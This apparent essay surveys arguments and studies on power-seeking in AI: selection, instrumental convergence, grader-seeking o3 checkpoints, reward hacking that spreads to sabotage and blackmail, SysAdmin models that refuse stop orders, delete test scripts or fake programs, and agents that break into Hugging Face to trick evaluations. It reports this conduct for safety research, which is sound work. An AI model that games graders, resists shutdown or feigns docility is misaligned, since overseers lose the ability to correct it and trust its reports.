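Tarsney also asked how much we can predict about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. He assumed that the agent maximizes its expected satisfaction, that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it prefers, that any set of preferences is possible, and that it prefers some outcomes to others. In his framework, a position gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

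An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something more. If a position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even accept a small risk to get there. So instrumental convergence has some truth to it, but most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases its prediction can fail.

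Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three become equally likely. In another position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The table shows the chance that each of two agents gets an outcome it likes.

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
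|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (likes three of the four) | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please (likes only one) | 33% | 50% |

The two agents want different kinds of power. Tarsney used examples like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose.

Instrumental convergence predicts behavior better for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent that maximizes expected satisfaction would find such power tempting, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. In a world of many competing agents, instrumental convergence predicts much less, because seeking power is risky and means giving up some desirable things, such as a quiet private life. Offices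 are full of competing agents, so the theorems explain little about why the purchasing manager wants forty staff. They would be more relevant to a highly capable AI agent that nobody could stop.

### Could selection make AI systems selfish?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will be subject to natural selection, contrary to what Zador and LeCun had assumed. Selection requires only that individuals differ, that some differences help them survive or multiply, and that copies inherit those differences. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies copy and build on some models and drop others. Because selection in nature usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI.

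The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Hendrycks's three conditions but reject the conclusion. In the wild, nobody decides which animals breed, so traits that help an animal survive and reproduce tend to spread. Dog breeders select for the traits they want. They have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so many breeds became meek and obedient. The three conditions hold in both cases, but the results are nearly opposite. AI systems currently resemble dogs more than wolves, because people decide which models to copy and release.

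Breeding isn't automatically safe. Some people bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Hendrycks also expects competition to override people's preferences, as companies and governments adopt whichever agents are most effective, even if they deceive and seek power. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely too, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and governments regulate them. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its designers understand it less well.

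They point out that early plant breeders knew nothing about genes either, and that some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. That example seems to support Hendrycks's case, though, because it shows that breeders who select for one trait can also get another they don't want. Similarly, if agents that hoard computing time finish more tasks, developers who keep the agents that finish the most tasks will also be selecting for hoarding. Human control protects less well against traits that come with good results than against traits that people can see and dislike.

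An agent that already wanted to survive, and knew how developers choose between models, might also hide such a trait by pretending to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They are right that selection wouldn't have created the first selfish agent. But reward in training or instrumental reasoning might have, and developers who choose models by how docile they appear would then fail to remove that agent.

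Boudry and Friederich do share Hendrycks's fear of AI systems that "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that pests are hard to eradicate because those best at evading our attempts to destroy them survive to reproduce. Feral AI systems that varied and competed for computing power could evolve in the same way. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems might design their own successors instead of relying on blind selection.

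### What is optimal and what an agent learns

Most of the theorems are about which actions best serve a given reward, and even the 2022 extension assumes that changing the rewards redirects the agent. None describes how training produces habits or goals. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that LeCun, Russell and the others had not made clear what they disagreed about. He thought that, depending on the danger they had in mind, they should have debated either how likely it is that seeking power is optimal or how likely agents are to learn to seek it.

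Training strengthens only the behavior an agent tries, so an agent may never learn to seek power even when doing so would have earned it more reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, leaving the first room is best under most possible reward functions, because far more outcomes lie outside the room than inside it, but the reinforcement learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave.

An agent may also learn to gather things it doesn't need. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests, although only opening chests earned a reward. Thorstad doubts that a broadly trained language model would make such a crude mistake. Still, the agent had no inherited drive to collect keys, and extra keys didn't increase its reward. It collected them because doing so had come before reward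 in training, much as a manager who was promoted after each budget increase might keep asking for money she never spends.

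## Language models trained by reward: what has been measured

The agent kept collecting useless keys because it had learned through reward to value them. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, boxes outnumbered keys throughout its training, so another key nearly always helped. A language model, by contrast, is pretrained on human writing before it receives any reward, and much of that writing is about people who want promotions, bigger budgets and control over others.

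### What corresponds to each explanation

Pretraining gives a language model something like a drive that exists before reward training. A model that can predict how an ambitious manager would finish an email can also write such emails, and it may act like that manager when it runs an office's software. The comparison is loose, because a pretrained model has no single character. It can continue a tyrant's diary or a hermit's, depending on the text it starts from. Pretraining supplies a range of tendencies, which later training can strengthen or weaken.

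Reward updates correspond to learning from success, and developers' choice of which versions to keep corresponds to promotion. The other two accounts also have counterparts.

| Explanation | Counterpart in a language model | How researchers can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior drive | Tendencies from pretraining | Test the model before any reward training |
| Learning | Reward updates | Compare copies saved at different points in one training run |
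| Selection | Developers keep some versions and drop others | Compare the kept versions with the dropped ones |
| Position effect | The permissions, tools and instructions a model works with | Give the same model different ones |
| Instrumental reasoning | The model works out that control would help, often in writing | Change what the model believes would help |

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training. Researchers can put an early and a late checkpoint in the same situation and see what the training in between changed. They can't do this with people, since nobody can return the purchasing manager to the day before her first promotion. Selection among models is harder to study, because outsiders seldom get to test the versions a company has dropped.

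Every current language model goes through pretraining before any training by reward, so none of them can show what reward would do alone. The nearest case to training by reward alone is a much simpler kind of agent.

### Agents trained to win text games

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text games in which the player reads a scene, chooses an action from a list and earns points for reaching goals. Labels on the scenes record how each choice affects the player's power, which includes physical energy, money, social standing and influence on other characters' well-being. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents trained by reward on ten of these games with a language model and a player that chose at random. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and the random player's power and harm are set at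 100.

| Player | Points | Power | Harm to others' well-being | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained by reward | 29.7 | 163.7 | 176.6 | 162.1 |
| Trained by reward, with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106.3 | 106.3 | 105.7 |
| Language model | 12.8 | 101.0 | 97.9 | 103.6 |
| Language model asked to act ethically | 12.4 | 99.4 | 100.6 | 97.0 |

The reward-trained agents gained 64% more power than the random player, while the language model gained about 1% more. The language model was Llama 2, which is small and now very old, and it scored hardly more points than the random player. A player that can't win the game won't gain whatever power comes with winning, so the result doesn't show that language models are less inclined to seek power. *AI Deception* (2023) reports that GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, also faced a trade-off between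 ethical behaviour and success when Pan and colleagues tested it.

The agents also don't seem to have learned to seek power in particular, since harm and ethical violations rose by about as much. The power score may have risen partly because it is totaled over the whole game, so an agent that survives longer scores higher.

The third row is the most informative. When a classifier judged an action harmful or power-seeking, training lowered the value that these agents estimated for it. They kept 89% of the ordinary agents' gain in points over the random player, but only 10% of the gain in power. Most of the power that the ordinary agents gathered was therefore unnecessary for scoring points. The purchasing manager also gathered more influence than the job needed, but the ordinary agents had no career or evolutionary history that could explain it. The most likely reason is that actions that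 won points often brought power too, and nothing in the ordinary training discouraged it.

Even these agents had some exposure to human attitudes, because they used a pretrained language model to read the scenes, and people wrote the stories and decided what would earn points. If ambition earns points in most adventure stories, an agent trained to win them will learn ambitious moves. Mujtaba and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each game and tested it on the same game, so we can't tell from the scores whether the agents would use these tactics in other settings.

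### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers use automated graders to score much of the work that language models do in training. A model that tries to get a high score from the grader and a model that tries to do what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model keeps track of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

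The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed those beliefs by training models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. In one set of documents, the grader prefers that programmers build lists with a compact expression called a comprehension, while users prefer an ordinary loop. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Two copies of the same model each learned from one set and then wrote code. The difference between them is

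$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of programs with feature $f$, such as comprehensions. $G_f$ means the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the opposing party, such as the users, prefers its alternative. If a model writes comprehensions 90% of the time when the grader prefers them and 30% of the time when the users prefer them, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero.

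The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models tend to recognize this as a test. One model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The researchers also had to describe two parties with opposing wishes, because when they described the wishes of only one, models assumed that the others agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European Union law favoured comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must favour them too.

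To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps always matched the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version. The unmodified model had also leaned towards the grader.

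They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the early to the late checkpoints. The rise was clear on short programming tasks, but the evidence was mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

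The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The researchers examined several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and none accounted for the rise.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

A preference for comprehensions is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

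| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that the leadership insisted on honesty made almost no difference, but learning that the grader insisted on it cut the rate to 9%. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report.

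The checkpoints come from one run, so they share the same pretraining, and nobody selected the late one for siding with the grader. This makes the comparison better evidence for learning than the studies of CEOs, in which success, skill and the board's trust occurred together. But it covers only one run of one model family, and training a model on invented documents may change it in ways the researchers didn't intend.

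Training also seems to have strengthened something more like a purpose than a simple habit, because the late checkpoint did whatever it believed would score well. A habit of breaking promises would have persisted whatever the grader rewarded, as the key collector's habit did. The model could be pursuing a high score for its own sake or as a means to some other end. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases, and their test can't distinguish them.

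Finally, the researchers tested models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where they could earn reward by editing the tests, a kind of cheating called *reward hacking*. On short tasks involving comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that cheating had made them more attentive to graders in general. The size of this effect depends on the model, or on how well the training worked. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more readily than Kimi K2.5.

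### Why reward-seeking is not yet influence-seeking

A model that writes comprehensions because it predicts the grader will favor them is deferring to the grader's preferences. It gains no permissions, money or authority over other agents. Similarly, an employee who writes every report the way her boss likes it may be a flatterer, but she doesn't control anyone. If the grader rewarded models for giving back permissions, a reward-seeking model would give them back.

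Reward-seeking could lead to influence-seeking in at least three ways. The grader may reward results that are easier to get with more control, as points were in the text games. A model might also try to control the grader so that it can give itself high scores. Or it may seek high scores as a means to influence, because they could keep it from being changed or help it gain influence later.

There are early signs of the second. Some o3 checkpoints searched for the grading program and read it, in up to a third of the samples on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. This gave them information they didn't need for the task, though not control over the program. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by the evaluator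 METR and Redwood, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how an evaluation scored them so that they could trick it.

Penalizing unnecessary control should stop a model that gathers control to earn reward, at least when it expects to be graded, but may not stop one that gathers control for another reason. Højmark and colleagues' method could help developers tell the two apart. Researchers could lead one copy of a model to expect that the grader rewards using as few permissions as possible, lead another to expect the opposite, and compare how much access each takes.

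### A test of unnecessary control

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured influence-seeking more directly. The study gave seven language models control of an isolated Linux computer and ordinary maintenance jobs, such as setting up remote login or creating an account for an auditor. It counted an action as power-seeking if the model acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted being stopped beyond what the job required. For example, a model asked to set up the auditor's account might also give itself unrestricted access.

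Each model worked through the same ten tasks in one long conversation and could see its test results as it went. The researchers repeated this ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 task attempts. In two of the conditions, they warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. In two, they told it that they would review its work for shortcuts.

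| Condition | Tasks flagged, out of 700 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither warning | 14 | 2.00% |
| Threat of termination | 7 | 1.00% |
| Announced review | 15 | 2.14% |
| Both | 15 | 2.14% |

The rate was lowest under the threat alone, whereas the threat should have raised it if models sought control mainly to protect themselves. However, the difference was seven tasks and could easily be due to chance. The threat did affect one model, Claude Opus 4.6. This model often checked its pass rate against the 70% limit and went back to repair tasks it had failed, openly stating that it wanted to stay above the limit. It did this much more often when the researchers had threatened it, which looks more like a position effect or instrumental reasoning than a standing wish to survive.

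### Correcting the judge

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the records and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these and rejected 11. They also checked a sample of the unflagged tasks, found nothing the judge had missed, and assumed that the same was true of all 2,749. The standard correction for a judge's errors is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

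The judge flagged 11 of 2,760 innocent tasks, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The researchers assumed that it caught every real case, a detection rate of 100%. The corrected figure is therefore (0.0182 − 0.0040)/(1 − 0.0040), or 1.43%, which is 40 out of 2,800.

The result depends heavily on that 100%. If the judge had caught only half of the real cases, the corrected rate would be 2.9%. Azarm and colleagues tested the judge on 40 runs in which they had explicitly told the model to seek power, and it flagged all 40. But it could still miss a model that seizes control quietly. The researchers had also adjusted the judge's instructions because it flagged too much at first, and told it not to count some unneeded use of administrator rights if this was standard practice.

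The average also hides large differences between models. The table's last two columns give average scores from 0 to 1 for behaviours that the researchers recorded separately and left out of the power-seeking rate.

| Model | Flagged, out of 400 | Corrected rate | Gaming the tests | Resisting an order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
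| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

Nearly half of the flagged tasks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it would sometimes guess what the next involved and start on it without instructions. Azarm and colleagues thought that some of this was confusion rather than an attempt to gain control. Their correction can't account for that, because it subtracts just under half a percentage point from every rate above zero, as if the judge were equally likely to misread every model. The judge flagged 27 of the other models' 2,400 tasks, or about 1.1%.

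Models were also flagged much more often on tasks that took more turns, at a rate of 8.7% for 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for five or fewer. More turns give a model more chances to do something unnecessary, but the rate rose about ninefold, while the number of turns rose less than that for most tasks. Struggling models may seek more access because they have run out of ordinary solutions, and they may also be more confused.

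### What the low rate leaves out

Partway through their runs, the models received a security alert that ordered them to abandon the task and included a code from their original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The main figure leaves out these refusals, even though the researchers define power-seeking to include resisting termination, so it may be more reassuring than it should be.

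The refusals are hard to interpret, though. Opus 4.6 wrote that the alerts were attempts to trick it, because they arrived as ordinary user messages and anyone who had seen the instructions could have copied the code. The researchers had no way to send it a system message mid-conversation. GPT-5.2 responded with a request for a signed message, which the setup didn't support. A careful human administrator might also refuse a suspicious order to stop work. Whatever caused the refusals, whether these models stopped depended on their own judgment of whether the order was valid, and developers who need to stop a model quickly can't rely on it to accept the order as genuine.

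The test-gaming scores fit Højmark and colleagues' results better than the power-seeking scores do. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini gamed the tests far more than they sought unnecessary control. GPT-5.2 deleted the test script when it couldn't configure a server, and GPT-5 mini built a fake program that gave the answers the tests expected. Both models' behavior seems to have been directed more at passing the tests than at controlling the computer.

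However, the two studies can't be compared directly. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, whereas the developers of all seven SysAdmin models had trained them further and chosen to release them. The low rate in SysAdmin could reflect the further training or the choice of which models to release. It also comes from tasks of at most 25 turns, in which extra control would have had little time to be useful, and from models well behind the strongest ones at the end of 2026.

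### Do learned tactics spread?

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which is a form of reward hacking, also behaved badly outside those tasks. The models sabotaged safety research, faked good behaviour and reasoned about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and told it which tricks would work. Misbehaviour elsewhere rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

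In one test, which is about influence, the model assists at a trading firm whose board will expand the AI trading programme, and with it the model's own role, if one more human manager breaks the financial rules. The model can frame a colleague by inventing a violation. In another test, it can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny averaged these two scores with eight others, covering deception, harmful requests and other problems. The models that had cheated did worse on most of the ten tests, so the rise was broad, but the average does not measure influence-seeking.

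Simple learning from reward doesn't fully explain the spread. In some runs, Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its scores elsewhere stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. Since the same tricks were rewarded either way, the difference must come from what cheating meant in each case. Jose and Stastny presume that pretraining links reward hacking with bad character, because human writing does, and that a model rewarded for cheating takes on more of that character unless it has been given an innocent reason. Similarly, a manager who overspends on her boss's orders has less reason to think of herself as a rule-breaker than one who does it secretly.

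Another possibility is that inoculated models learned to misbehave only when given permission, and so looked better in tests that didn't give it. Højmark and colleagues mention evidence that inoculation can leave unwanted behaviour in place, and Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication found no measurable benefit from it.

The researchers also tried to change the link between reward hacking and other bad behaviour. Before the reward training, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning, and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the models that had never seen the documents. The worst of the five ordinary runs scored 0.36 and the best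 of the four runs with documents scored 0.37, where higher scores mean worse behaviour. A model's stated views can therefore be a poor guide to how further reward training will change it, just as students' statements about responsible leadership were a poor guide to how they divided money.

The spread has been inconsistent in other experiments with open models, and some models learned a wide range of cheats without becoming noticeably worse at anything else. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found that models picked up reward hacking when as little as 1% of the examples they imitated contained it. Reinforcement learning then brought the hacking back, strengthened it and spread it beyond the original kind of task.

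### Training good behaviour by reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers tested whether good tactics can spread, as bad ones can. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They chose the traits partly with power-seeking in mind. A comparison model received the same amount of training with only the usual data.

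The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. MACHIAVELLI was one of the tests on which the model improved.

The researchers also trained a model whose 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on programming problems that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Learning to be honest about health apparently made it less likely to cheat at programming, which would be surprising if reward taught only separate tactics for separate tasks.

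Højmark and colleagues warn that better scores on tests of good behaviour could also come from a model becoming good at guessing what graders want. Rewarding a model for honesty could make it honest or teach it that graders like honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model resisted harmful instructions better than the comparison model did, and kept more of its good behaviour after they trained it to give bad medical advice. These results make it less likely that the model was just guessing what graders want, but don't rule it out. A stronger check would be to convince the model that its grader rewards deception and see whether it stays honest.
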